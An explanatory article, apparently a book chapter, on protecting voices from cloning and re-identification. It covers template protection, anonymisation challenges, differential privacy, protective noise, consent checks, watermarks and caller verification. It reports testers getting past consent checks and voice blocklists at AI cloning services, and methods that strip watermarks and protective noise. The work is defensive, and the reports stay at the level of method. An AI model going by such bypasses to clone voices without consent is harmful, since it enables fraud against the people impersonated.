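A current image generator could turn the same voice into a much more lifelike portrait than one from 2019 could. The extra detail would come from the generator's training photographs, not from Anna. If the stranger then searched the internet for that face, the search could lead to another woman who happens to look like it.

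### Protecting stored voiceprints

A company can do most about the first of the three kinds of reconstruction, because it controls how it stores voiceprints. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 requires stored biometric references to be irreversible and unlinkable, as Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019) note in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-Based Privacy Protection Against Informed Attackers*. Irreversible means that a thief cannot recover the biometric data behind a reference, and unlinkable means that nobody can tell whether references in two databases belong to the same person.

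An ordinary voiceprint meets neither requirement. Software can generate matching speech from it, and two voiceprints of Anna from the same software are similar by design. Encrypting the database helps if the thief does not get the key, but the bank normally has to decrypt a voiceprint for each comparison.

One solution is a revocable transform, a secret rule that scrambles every voiceprint before the bank stores or compares it. In the earlier example, Anna's stored voiceprint was (2, 1, 2) and a new call gave (2, 2, 1), with a similarity of 0.89. If the bank's rule swaps the first and third numbers and reverses the sign of the second, the voiceprints become (2, −1, 2) and (1, −2, 2), and their similarity is still 0.89.

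If the database leaks, the bank can choose a new rule, such as moving the first number to the end and reversing its sign. It has to apply this rule to a fresh recording of Anna or a safely stored original. Her new reference is (1, 2, −2), which has a similarity of −0.44 to the stolen one. Two companies with different rules would also hold references that do not match. Real transforms mix hundreds of numbers but are still quick to compute.

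This kind of scrambling doesn't reduce accuracy, but a thief who also steals the rule can reverse it. To prevent that, the transform has to discard information, which can let more voices pass as Anna's. Suppose the bank keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. Anna's voiceprint becomes (+, +, +), from which nobody can recover the original numbers. A stranger's voiceprint, (1, 5, 1), had a similarity of 0.58 to Anna's, just below the bank's threshold of 0.60. It also becomes (+, +, +) and now matches hers perfectly.

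Encrypted comparison avoids this loss. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply numbers without decrypting them, so a server can calculate the similarity of two voiceprints without seeing either. A separate party with the key decrypts only the result. The score is practically the same as without encryption, so accuracy barely changes. However, encrypted arithmetic is much slower than ordinary arithmetic, and encrypted numbers take up much more space. Checking one caller against a 256-number voiceprint takes 256 multiplications, which may be acceptable, but searching a list of a million people takes 256 million.

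Neither method stops an attack that uses only similarity scores. Hwang and colleagues never saw the enrolled voiceprint in their tests on other systems, so encrypting it would have made no difference. A bank can make such attacks much harder by telling callers only whether they passed and by limiting failed attempts. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison of earlier research, an attack that received only accept-or-reject decisions needed at least 10,000 attempts and a sample of the victim's voice.

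Template protection also does not stop a clone made from a recording, because the bank applies its current rule to the clone's voice just as it would to Anna's, and the results still match.

*I'm Hearing (Different) Voices* (Turner, Lovisotto and colleagues, 2022) describes AltVoice, a system meant to give users a voice they can replace. It turns the user's speech into text, then speaks the text in an artificial voice generated from a secret that only the user knows. Because only text passes between the two steps, the artificial voice carries no trace of the user's own. A user could enrol at a bank with this voice and switch to another after a leak, without the bank having to change its software.

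The artificial voices were not easy to link to the users' real ones, but Turner and colleagues found that they sounded too unnatural and too similar to one another. The bank could mistake two customers with similar artificial voices for each other, which would undermine its check. A bank that uses a spoofing detector to defend against cloning might also reject Anna's artificial voice because it is synthetic.

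## Altering recordings before they are shared

The best time to protect a voice is before a recording is shared, because its owner can't recall it once strangers have copied it. A clinic that wants researchers to study its phone calls can first replace every caller's voice with a different one. Someone who posts videos and wants friends to recognise her voice can instead add faint noise designed to make cloning fail. A phone can also process speech on the device and send out only the words, or nothing.

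### Replacing the voice and keeping the words

Most systems for speaker anonymisation use voice conversion, the technique that lets a fraudster speak as Anna, but they convert her voice into one that listeners cannot connect with her. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe a typical design, which serves as a reference system in a research competition that began in 2020. It works in five steps:

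1. A speech recognition network turns the recording into numbers that describe which sounds the speaker makes at each moment.
2. Other software measures how the pitch rises and falls.
3. Another network computes the speaker's voiceprint.
4. The system finds the 200 least similar voiceprints in a pool of other speakers, picks 100 of them at random and averages them.
5. A synthesiser produces new speech from the original sounds, the original pitch and the averaged voiceprint.

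The result has Anna's words in the voice of somebody who does not exist. But it keeps her pitch curve, which is the melody of her speech, and the numbers from the first step also contain traces of how she pronounces things. Later designs try to reduce both leaks. Some replace each description of a sound with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which preserves less personal detail. Another multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4.

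### Why the error rate depends on the attacker

A bank wants its voice check to have a low equal error rate (EER), but a high EER is a good result for anonymisation because it measures the errors of the attacker's software. An EER of 50% means the software does no better than guessing.

Suppose the clinic's anonymised calls leak, and a stranger wants to find Anna's by using a video with her name on it. If the stranger does not know that the calls were anonymised, they compare the video with the calls directly and find no match. A stranger who knows can run the video through the same anonymiser, so that it has the same distortions as the calls. A more determined one also anonymises thousands of other people's recordings and uses them to train software to recognise speakers by the traces of their voices that survive anonymisation.

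Srivastava and colleagues showed that the protection from voice conversion depends heavily on the attacker's software and knowledge of the conversion. They used a method that stretches and compresses the frequencies of a voice, choosing a new target voice at random each time. An attacker who was unaware of the conversion and used older recognition software had an equal error rate (EER) of 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the speakers seemed well hidden. With newer software, the unaware attacker's EER fell to 27.4%. Training the newer software on converted speech lowered it to 6.3%, not far from the 4.3% for unaltered recordings.

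Another of their tests always converted a given speaker's speech to the same target voice. An attacker who knew the conversion method but not the targets had an EER of 43.0%. An attacker who also knew each speaker's target had an EER of 0.2%, much lower than for the original speech, presumably because the new voices were easier to tell apart than the real ones. A fixed target voice therefore protects Anna only as long as nobody knows it is hers.

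### What happened when the attackers improved

In the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, 13 teams submitted 36 anonymisation systems. The organisers' attacker trained on speech from each system before trying to recognise the speakers. Other software measured how many words it misrecognised in the anonymised speech and how often it recognised which of four emotions an actor was expressing:

| Recording | Attacker's EER | Words misrecognised | Emotions recognised |
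|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Voice conversion with a separate emotion component | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Audio codec that separates words, identity and emotion | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| Random choice between two methods | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Speech turned into text and back into speech | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

Only six of the 36 systems reached an EER of 40%, and at least two of those, including the audio codec in the table, did not follow the competition's rules. The system that converted speech to text and back hid speakers almost perfectly, because text contains no pitch or timing, but it also lost nearly all the emotion. Guessing the emotion would be right 25% of the time, and the software almost never recognised sadness.

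The system that chose at random converted some recordings to text and back to speech, and used a form of voice conversion on the others. Its average EER of 41.3% can mislead, because systems that used only that form of voice conversion typically had EERs of no more than 10%. People whose recordings went through voice conversion were probably much less safe than the average suggests, especially if an attacker could tell the two kinds of output apart.

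The organisers then invited researchers to attack seven of the anonymisers. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) report in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* that eleven teams took part and that the best attacks lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points. The most successful team adapted an existing speaker recognition network to anonymised speech instead of training a new one. The best anonymisers still kept the EER above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection.

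For the 2026 competition, the organisers built a stronger attacker of their own. It learns from about 9,000 hours of converted speech before it adapts to a particular anonymiser, according to *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues). *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (Panariello, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives results for both attackers against the same two anonymisers. With the new attacker, the EER fell from 30.3% to 14.3% for one anonymiser and from 34.3% to 21.3% for the other.

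Part of that fall may come from the test, because the 2026 version also compares women's voices with men's, which may be easier to tell apart. *LiveAnon* (2026), which presents an anonymiser for live speech, treats the 2024 and 2026 figures as not directly comparable because of the stronger attacker. Still, the anonymisers had not changed, and 14.3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The 2026 plan gives results for the four methods that Rahman and colleagues used in their experiment with 72 celebrities:

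| Recording | Attacker's EER | Words misrecognised | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 3.9% | 1.8% | 71.1% |
| McAdams | 4.7% | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| STTTS | 16.9% | 4.3% | 35.2% |
| NAC | 14.3% | 5.9% | 42.8% |
| ASRBN | 21.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% |

The McAdams method, which shifts the formants with a formula and needs no neural network, made speech harder to understand and gave speakers practically no protection. The other three methods protected speakers better, but all of them lost much of the emotion in the speech.

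### How pitch and timing give a speaker away

Miao and colleagues also compared two versions of an anonymiser in French, Spanish, English and German. Both turned the speech into text and synthesised it in an artificial voice. One also copied the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing, while the other generated them from the text. The average EER was 11.8% with the speaker's own delivery and 40.5% without it. Much of what identified these speakers was therefore how they talked, and changing only the sound of the voice did not hide that.

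Discarding the speaker's own delivery gave less protection in English, where the equal error rate (EER) was only 22.7%, than in French, Spanish and German, where it was above 45%. Both versions also damaged the speech badly. In the version without the original delivery, 22% of words were misrecognised, compared with 5.7% in the original recordings, and software recognised emotions no better than by guessing.

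An anonymiser that performs well on average may still leave some people exposed. In the 2024 competition, one system had an equal error rate (EER) of 34% for women but 20% for men, meaning that men were easier to identify. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers are consistently easy or hard to identify, because the risk to each person depends strongly on the anonymiser and the attack. The same person could therefore be safe with one anonymiser and exposed with another, and nobody could tell which from the published averages.

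### What a home address adds

Recordings often come with other information, such as the area where the caller lives. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much this information helps an attacker single out a speaker.

No public collection links voices to detailed home locations, so the researchers created one. They took 22,024 speakers from the English part of Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, and anonymised their speech with the five-step design described above. They then assigned each speaker an invented home in Rutland, an English county, matching the number, ages and sexes of people in each area to the 2021 UK census.

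The attacker had to find a rule that fitted exactly one speaker, such as "sounds at least this similar to the known recording and lives in this area". That can happen by luck. In a group of 365 people, the rule "born on 15 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, even if whoever chose the date knows nothing about the group. If a rule fits each of n people with probability 1/n, the chance that it fits exactly one is:

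n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

For large groups, this is about 37%. A result tells us something about the voice only if it is higher. The table gives the results for 12,800 speakers with one short recording each and an attacker who had trained on anonymised speech:

| What the attacker knows besides the voice | Average number of candidates | Singled out by luck | Singled out in the test |
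|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Large census area | 2,583 | 36.8% | 41.9% |
| Medium census area | 540 | 36.8% | 49.3% |
| Smallest census area | 123 | 37.0% | 58.5% |
| Smallest census area, and the speaker lives alone | 24 | 37.8% | 71.8% |

With the anonymised voice but no location, the attacker did only 1.2 percentage points better than chance. Knowing the smallest area and that the speaker lived alone raised this advantage to 34 points. The remaining traces of the voice were often enough to pick out one person from 24, though not from 12,800. Testing the audio alone would not have revealed this risk.

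The 71.8% includes every case in which the rule fitted exactly one speaker, even the wrong one, so it is not the share of speakers correctly identified. The researchers also assumed that the attacker's information about homes was correct. But they assigned homes without listening to the voices, so the attacker could not use local accents, as a real one might.

Knowing where only 10% of the speakers lived was enough for the attacker to single out a larger share than with voices alone. Longer recordings made the location less important. In a group of 3,200 speakers, the attacker singled out 42% from one utterance, 55% from three and 95% from 30, without knowing where anyone lived. A clinic that shares anonymised calls can therefore reduce the risk by giving a county instead of a neighbourhood, but this will help little if it also shares long conversations.

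### Differential privacy: a limit for every attacker

All these error rates describe attackers that somebody has already built, and the next one may be better. Differential privacy is a mathematical definition that limits what any attacker can learn, including one with software that does not exist yet. The version used for sharing speech requires that, for any two possible recordings x and x′ and any set S of possible results,

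Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(x′) ∈ S]

Here A is an anonymiser that makes random choices, Pr means probability and e is about 2.718. Suppose x is Anna's recording and x′ is her neighbour Beth's. Any output the anonymiser can produce from Anna's recording must also be possible from Beth's, with a probability at most e^ε times smaller. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means better protection.

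If an attacker initially thinks Anna and Beth are equally likely to be the speaker, ε limits how sure the attacker can become after hearing the result:

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Greatest possible certainty that it was Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 100 | a number with 44 digits | practically 100% |

*Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (Tsaprazlis, Varsamis and colleagues, November 2026) applied this definition to speech. Their system reduces a recording to a transcript and a voiceprint and discards everything else. It then changes the voiceprint and has a speech synthesiser read the transcript in the new voice. They tried two ways of changing the voiceprint: adding random noise to its numbers and replacing it with a donor's.

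Adding noise to the voiceprint worked badly. It hid speakers well at budgets up to about 2,600, but near that level the formula allows a ratio so large that it guarantees nothing. Budgets small enough to give a meaningful guarantee require so much noise that the voiceprint no longer resembles a human voice. The synthesiser then often kept producing generic speech instead of stopping. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suspect that attackers failed at these small budgets because the speech was broken, not because the system had hidden the speakers.

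The other method uses 527 donor voices from a public collection. The system chooses a donor at random but favours those who sound more like the speaker. The probability of choosing a donor is proportional to e^(εs/4), where s is the cosine similarity between the donor's voiceprint and the speaker's. With ε = 4, a donor with a similarity of 0.6 is about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with a similarity of 0.2. With ε = 0, all donors are equally likely.

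At budgets up to about 100, attackers did no better than guessing when the system chose a new donor for every recording. When each speaker kept one donor for all recordings, attackers did no better than guessing at any budget tested. But the formula gives practically no guarantee at a budget of 100, so the good results there again depend on which attackers the researchers tried. None of those attackers had trained on anonymised speech, unlike the attackers in the VoicePrivacy Challenge.

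The guarantee is meaningful at budgets around 1, where the choice of donor is nearly random. A larger budget weakens the guarantee but makes the new voice more like the original. In a test with 100,000 artificial donors, the average similarity to the speaker was 0.004 with a random choice, 0.22 at a budget of 10 and 0.67 at a budget of 50. Someone who only wants to hide their identity doesn't need that resemblance and can use a random voice.

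The altered recordings lost little of their usefulness in most respects. Software misrecognised fewer than 8% of the words, the speech sounded about as natural as the originals, and spoken commands remained about as easy to classify. With added noise, emotions became harder to recognise as protection increased. With donor voices, emotion recognition hardly changed from one budget to another, even though Anna's own tone is lost at every budget because the synthesiser receives only the transcript and a donor's voice.

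The guarantee also covers only the voiceprint. If Anna gives her name or mentions her street, the altered recording will still contain it. If all her recordings use the same donor's voice, someone who identifies her from what she says in one can find the others by that voice. Using a new donor each time avoids this, but every further recording weakens the overall guarantee. The donors are real people, and they may not want their voices used for strangers' words. Tsaprazlis and colleagues suggest synthetic donors where a collection's licence does not allow this use.

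Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026), in *DP-VOXLET*, tried to keep more of the original speech by adding noise to a compressed form of the voiceprint and leaving the rest of the recording unchanged. Fewer than 4% of the words were misrecognised. Their privacy guarantee depends on the assumption that the unchanged content reveals nothing about the speaker.

Their results cast doubt on that assumption. According to the paper's formula, no attacker should have had an EER below about 48% at the highest noise level, but the attacker in the test reached 41.2%. Information about the speakers must therefore have got past the noise, most likely through the content that the system left unchanged. Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks are possible but consider them minimal.

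### Adding noise to stop cloning

A protective perturbation is a small change added to a recording to make cloning from it fail. Anna could use one on her videos and still sound like herself to her friends. Developers treat the search for the right change as an optimisation problem:

maximise D(f(x + δ), f(x)), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ r

In this formula, x is the recording, δ is the added noise and f is the part of a cloning system that analyses the voice. D measures how far the noise moves the result of that analysis away from Anna's real voice, and r limits the size of the noise so that people hardly hear it. Software starts with a little noise and calculates which tiny changes would increase D the most. It makes those changes, reduces any noise that exceeds r and repeats this, often hundreds of times.

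In 2023, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis presented AntiFake, an early system of this kind. It aimed to make a clone sound like someone other than the speaker. Its developers reported that it protected more than 95% of samples against five speech synthesisers. Those synthesisers are now several generations old, so the figure does not predict how well AntiFake would work against current cloning services.

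SafeSpeech (2025) addresses fraudsters who train a cloning system on many of the victim's recordings instead of giving it one short sample. It computes the noise using a substitute model, and the noise is meant to disrupt other systems too. Anna needs it to do so because she can't know which software a fraudster will use.

Panariello and colleagues measured the trade-off between protection and sound quality for a related purpose. Their noise does not prevent cloning but stops an attacker from using a named recording to search anonymised ones. If Anna adds it to her videos and the stranger runs them through the clinic's anonymiser, the output becomes largely unintelligible and is useless for comparison. The table gives their results for one anonymiser and the 2026 attacker:

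| Limit on the noise | Attacker's EER | Words misrecognised in the protected recording | Sound quality (maximum 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 14.3% | 1.9% | Original |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 2.1% | 4.48 |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 4.30 |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 7.0% | 3.51 |
| No limit | 45.1% | 29.6% | 2.55 |

Noise that hardly affected the sound gave only modest protection, and noise that left the attacker nearly guessing clearly reduced the sound quality. With another anonymiser, the noise caused far fewer misrecognised words (2.2% at a limit of 0.3). The method also requires Anna to protect every recording that an attacker might find, including those she posted years ago.

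### What compression and cleaning do to the noise

A protective perturbation consists of details that listeners barely notice. Video sites and phone networks discard such details when they compress sound, and noise-removal software is designed to remove them, so both are likely to weaken the protection. Developers can optimise the perturbation to survive the kinds of compression they expect, but this usually requires more noise or gives less protection.

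Changes unrelated to sound quality can also make the noise less effective. In early experiments, Panariello and colleagues found that adding silence to the end of a recording could weaken theirs, so they adjusted the optimisation to allow for it. They also tested three ways of removing the noise, including a model trained on speech containing such noise, and report that the benefit persisted. But they knew exactly which anonymiser the attacker would have to use, whereas protection against cloning has to work against software that its developers may never have seen.

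*De-AntiFake* (2025) tested noise added to recordings to prevent voice cloning. It found that existing cleaning methods removed a considerable part of the protection, though the cleaned recordings still made worse clones than untouched ones. A method designed to restore the speech after cleaning worked better for the attacker. Adding noise can therefore hinder a careless fraudster who wants to clone Anna's voice, but a determined one can clean the recording, wait for better software or look for an older video without the noise.

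### Keeping speech on the device, or sending only text

Anna would not need any of these methods if the audio never left her phone. Software on the phone can carry out a spoken command or write down a dictated note without sending the recording to a company. The company then has no audio to sell, use for training or lose in a breach like those at Hello Gym and Abceed. This does not protect her from malicious software on the phone or from anyone who records her in a meeting or on a call.

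Uploading a voiceprint would undo much of this protection, even if the audio stayed on the phone. An app that transcribes speech on the company's server protects Anna less than one that transcribes it on the phone, because the server has to receive the recording and Anna has to trust the company to delete it.

If the phone transcribes the speech and sends only the text, the recipient never gets the voice. Nobody can clone Anna's voice or compute her voiceprint from a transcript. The 2024 competition gives some idea of how well this works, since the system that first converted speech to text was the one whose speakers the attacker could hardly tell apart. It also shows that the text leaves out information carried by the voice. A counsellor who reads a transcript does not hear that the caller is crying, and a doctor cannot listen for hoarseness.

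Text also keeps everything Anna says about herself, including her name, her address and the story of her illness, so a clinic would have to remove such details separately. Even then, language models can sometimes match speakers by their choice of words alone. Text doesn't help where her real voice is needed, as on a call to her father or in a voice check at her bank.

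## Consent checks, watermarks and verifying the caller

Anna cannot take back the videos that strangers have already copied, so any further protection has to come later. A voice-cloning company can refuse to copy her voice without her permission, or hide a signal in the speech its software produces. Phone companies can check whether a caller has the right to use the number shown on the screen, and her father can hang up and call her himself.

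### Asking the speaker for consent

The weakest check is a box that customers tick to declare that they have the right to clone a voice. Scammers will tick it falsely. The box mainly helps the company, which can later ban the customer for making a false declaration.

A spoken statement is harder to fake. Microsoft requires one for its "personal voice" feature. The speaker gives their name, names the company that will use the voice, and acknowledges that the company will create a synthetic version of it. Microsoft also uses the statement to check that the speaker is the person in the voice sample. A fraudster with Anna's videos has plenty of her speech, but no recording of her making the statement.

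However, the wording of the consent statement is public, and customers can upload the recording as a finished file. Someone could therefore generate it with a voice clone made in other software, and a good clone can score about as high in a voice comparison as the real speaker. A company can make this harder by asking for a random sentence on the spot, but live voice conversion could still produce it. The company therefore also needs a spoofing detector, which can make mistakes.

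Strict checks also shut out some honest customers. ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the cloning company's account of its safeguards, mentions users who have lost the ability to speak through accident or illness. They may have old recordings of their voice but be unable to read a sentence aloud.

Checking the customer's identity with a payment card or passport gives investigators a name if someone misuses Anna's voice, but it does not show that she agreed. A fraudster with a stolen card can also get around this check.

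### What happened when people tested the checks

The best-known test is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which the American consumer organisation published in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio with six products, and succeeded easily with four. Justin Brookman, the organisation's director of technology policy, described the results to a US Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025):

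| Product | Consent check | Name or email address enough to sign up | Cloned easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar declaration | No | Yes |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar declaration | Yes | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar declaration | Yes | Yes |
| Descript | Specific spoken phrase | Yes | No |
| Resemble AI | Specific spoken phrase | No | No |

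Biometric Update quotes Consumer Reports' finding that five of the six products had "easily bypassable safeguards". Four of these had no technical check of consent. The fifth, Resemble AI, asked for a live recording, but according to Gülen (2025), in *Consumer Reports: AI voice cloning tools have almost no security checks*, the researchers got past this by playing it a recording. The sixth product, Descript, used a consent statement that was harder to fake without a clone from another service.

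Consumer Reports deliberately chose companies with a range of practices, so its result of four out of six is not an estimate for the whole market. Testing with one employee's voice was enough to show that a check was missing, but it could not measure how many fraudsters the other checks stop.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a later test of Speechify that the advocacy group ran with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles. By July 2026, Speechify asked customers to read a script aloud before it cloned a voice. The testers instead played a recording of different words, and Speechify accepted it. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file.

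The testers cloned the voices of a private person and former US president Joe Biden. They also had Speechify's voices read several scam messages, including one from a frightened grandchild who needs $5,000 for bail. The software blocked none of them. Consumer Reports had recommended that companies automatically refuse phrases common in scams, which might have caught the message about bail. But such filters could also block an actor who needs the same lines for a radio play, and a careful fraudster can reword them.

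These allegations come from a group that wants regulators to act against Speechify, though a regulator could easily repeat the test. The group's claim that misuse leaves no trail to a real person is less convincing. The complaint lists cloning as a feature of a $19-a-month plan, which would normally leave a payment record, but the group also reports that customers could clone a voice in one Speechify product and use it in another without paying. The complaint does not make clear whether a fraudster could avoid payment at every step.

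### Blocking particular voices

In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary election. A political consultant and a magician had made the clone with ElevenLabs' software. The company then barred customers from cloning a list of "no-go voices", but journalists at 404 Media got around the restriction and cloned Biden's voice. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested several services with politicians' voices. NPR's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) quotes ElevenLabs' reply that there was "further work to be done". ElevenLabs still blocks the cloning of celebrities' voices and other "high risk" voices.

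A company can enforce such a list by comparing each uploaded sample with the voiceprints of everyone on it. This is open-set identification, so false matches increase with the length of the list. With the freely available system that Peri and colleagues tested, a company that blocked 500 famous voices would turn away about one honest customer in six. Better software and longer samples would reduce the errors, but the list could still cover only a small fraction of the people at risk.

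A list that protected Anna would also have to include her voiceprint. If the list covered everyone, the cloning company would hold the whole population's voiceprints, which a thief could use to rebuild voices. Blocking is therefore more practical for presidents than for hospital employees.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how often blocking works. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo and two other cloning companies, and the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published her letters. She asked ElevenLabs how many attempts to clone a blocked voice it had detected, how many it had stopped in real time and how many had succeeded. Outsiders would need those numbers to calculate how often blocking succeeds, although the company cannot count attempts it never noticed.

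### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks applies when someone downloads a cloning model and runs it on their own computer, because no company is involved to require an account, ask for proof of consent or block a voice. The developer can include a watermarking step in the published code, but users can delete it. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

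Consent checks at commercial services can still stop fraudsters who lack the time or skill to set up their own software. It is unclear how many fraudsters this describes, and the number probably shrinks as free models become easier to use. Brookman argues that most fraudsters use cheap products that companies already sell rather than building their own tools. Müller and Choong's listeners also found commercial clones harder to recognise than most other kinds, so a fraudster who lost access to them might have to use less convincing ones. But clones made with openly available systems often got past the voice check in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

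### How a watermark works

An audio watermark is a signal, embedded in speech, that people cannot hear but software can detect. In some systems, one neural network adds the watermark to finished audio by making tiny changes to the sound, and a second learns to recognise those changes, including in copies that the developers have deliberately damaged. Other systems embed the watermark while generating the speech, by influencing which acoustic tokens the language model produces.

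Suppose a secret key divides all possible tokens into two equal groups, green and red, in a way that changes from one position to the next. The generator slightly prefers green tokens, which listeners cannot hear. A detector with the key turns the recording back into tokens and counts the green ones. In speech without the watermark, about half should be green. If g of the n tokens are green, the detector can calculate how far this is from what chance would produce:

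z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

For 120 green tokens out of 200, z is 20/7.07, or about 2.8. The table shows how likely a share of at least 60% is without a watermark, assuming that the tokens behave like independent coin tosses:

| Tokens in the clip | Green tokens | Chance of at least this many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 25% |
| 200 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

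A very short clip therefore cannot prove much, even if the watermark is undamaged. The operator also has to choose a threshold. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 117, the detector would wrongly find a watermark in about 1% of unmarked clips. Detectors for watermarks added to finished audio produce a different kind of score, but the operator sets the threshold in the same way, by measuring how unmarked recordings score.

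### False alarms after compression and noise

A threshold that works on clean recordings may fail on compressed or noisy ones. *KeyBound* (2026) presents a watermark and compares it with others, including AudioSeal, a well-known openly available one. Its researchers first set each threshold so that 1% of clean, unmarked clips caused a false alarm. They then damaged the recordings and measured the false alarms again. Finally, they calculated how many watermarks each detector would find with a threshold that brought false alarms on the damaged recordings back down to the intended rate:

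| Watermark and damage | Watermarks found, original threshold | False alarms, original threshold | Watermarks found, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeyBound, loud noise | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| AudioSeal, compression with the codec EnCodec | 85% | 58% | 9% |

AudioSeal's 85% overstates how well its watermark survived, because most of it came from the codec, which raised the scores of all recordings, marked or not. KeyBound's watermark survived the noise, since its detector could still separate marked from unmarked clips after the adjustment. But an investigator can make that adjustment only by knowing what happened to the recording, which would be difficult to establish for a clip that has passed through a phone network, a messaging app and a noise filter.

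*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) found the same weakness in AudioSeal. After eight rounds of EnCodec compression, AudioSeal's detector raised false alarms on 46% to 75% of unmarked synthetic clips, depending on the model that produced them. The other methods stayed at or below 2.5% under every codec tested. On 1,000 recordings of human speech, most of the other methods raised false alarms on at most 1.6% in the conditions where the researchers compared all the methods, but AudioSeal's usual threshold did not work.

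Both papers present rivals to AudioSeal, so their researchers had an interest in finding its faults, though they found the same one independently. Most recordings go through fewer than eight rounds of compression, and EnCodec is the kind of neural codec that voice generators use, not one found on ordinary phone lines. The results show that a survival rate means little without the false-positive rate under the same conditions, but they do not show that AudioSeal fails on phone calls.

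These tests mostly concern damage to recordings in ordinary use. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SweepMark*, tried to remove four kinds of watermark while largely preserving the words, and report average success rates of 92% and 96% on two collections of speech.

### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

A recording without a detectable watermark may be genuine. It may also be synthetic and come from a service that does not add watermarks, a downloaded model, or a service whose detector the investigator does not have. Someone may also have removed the watermark, or compression may have destroyed it.

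Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 100 use cloned voices. Thirty of the clones come from services whose watermarks the bank can detect, and 80% of those watermarks survive the phone line, so the bank finds 24 clones and misses 76. If its detector also raises false alarms on 1% of the genuine calls, 98,977 calls have no detected watermark. About one in 1,300 of these uses a clone, compared with one in 1,000 of all calls, so a missing watermark is very weak evidence that a call is genuine.

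Finding a watermark is more informative, provided that false alarms are very rare. In this example, the check would produce 999 false alarms and only 24 correct ones, so a bank that checked every call would need a false-positive rate much lower than 1%. Even a genuine watermark does not prove fraud, because someone who has lost their voice may be using a clone of it. If a watermarking tool is public, someone could also add a mark to a real recording to make it look synthetic.

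Other marks of origin have similar limits. ElevenLabs supports C2PA, a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file, but a phone call transmits only the sound, not the file. The company also offers a public classifier for detecting clips made with its software. This could help police who have a recording and suspect ElevenLabs was used, but a negative result would not rule out other generators. Laws that require companies to label synthetic audio are also limited because people can ignore them.

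### What a verified phone number establishes

Phone companies can check the number without analysing the voice. In the United States they use a pair of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required large companies to adopt by June 2021. When someone makes a call, their phone company attaches a digital signature that covers the caller's number, the number called, the time and a rating. The recipient's phone company checks the signature to make sure that nobody has changed these details on the way. The rating has three levels:

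| Rating | What the phone company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has the right to use this number |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they have the right to use this number |
| C | It received the call from another network and cannot vouch for the caller |

This addresses calls like the one in Boone County, where a parent saw their daughter's name and number on the screen. A phone company that follows the rules should not give an A rating to a call from a fraudster using the daughter's number. The recipient's phone company can then withhold a "verified" mark, show a warning or block the call. But a low rating alone is weak evidence of fraud, since many legitimate calls from abroad also get a C, and older parts of the phone network cannot carry the signature.

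An A rating shows only that the customer may use the number. A fraudster who rents a number legally can get an A rating, and the signature contains no information about the person speaking. Deborah Del Mastro answered a call from an unknown number, and the caller claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. Even a perfect check would have confirmed only that the number was real, not who was speaking.

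The check also depends on the honesty and care of the first phone company. The calls with Biden's voice falsely displayed the number of a former Democratic official in New Hampshire, and Lingo Telecom, which put them on the network, gave them an A rating. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay a $1 million penalty to settle the FCC's case. Calls and messages through apps such as WhatsApp do not use this system.

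### Phones that listen for a scam

Some phones can check what a caller says for signs of fraud. Google introduced Scam Detection for its Pixel phones in November 2024. If the owner switches it on, an AI model analyses the conversation as it happens for typical patterns, such as a supposed bank employee urging the customer to move money. If it finds one, it warns the owner with a sound, a vibration and a message on the screen. The model runs on the phone, so the audio does not have to leave the device.

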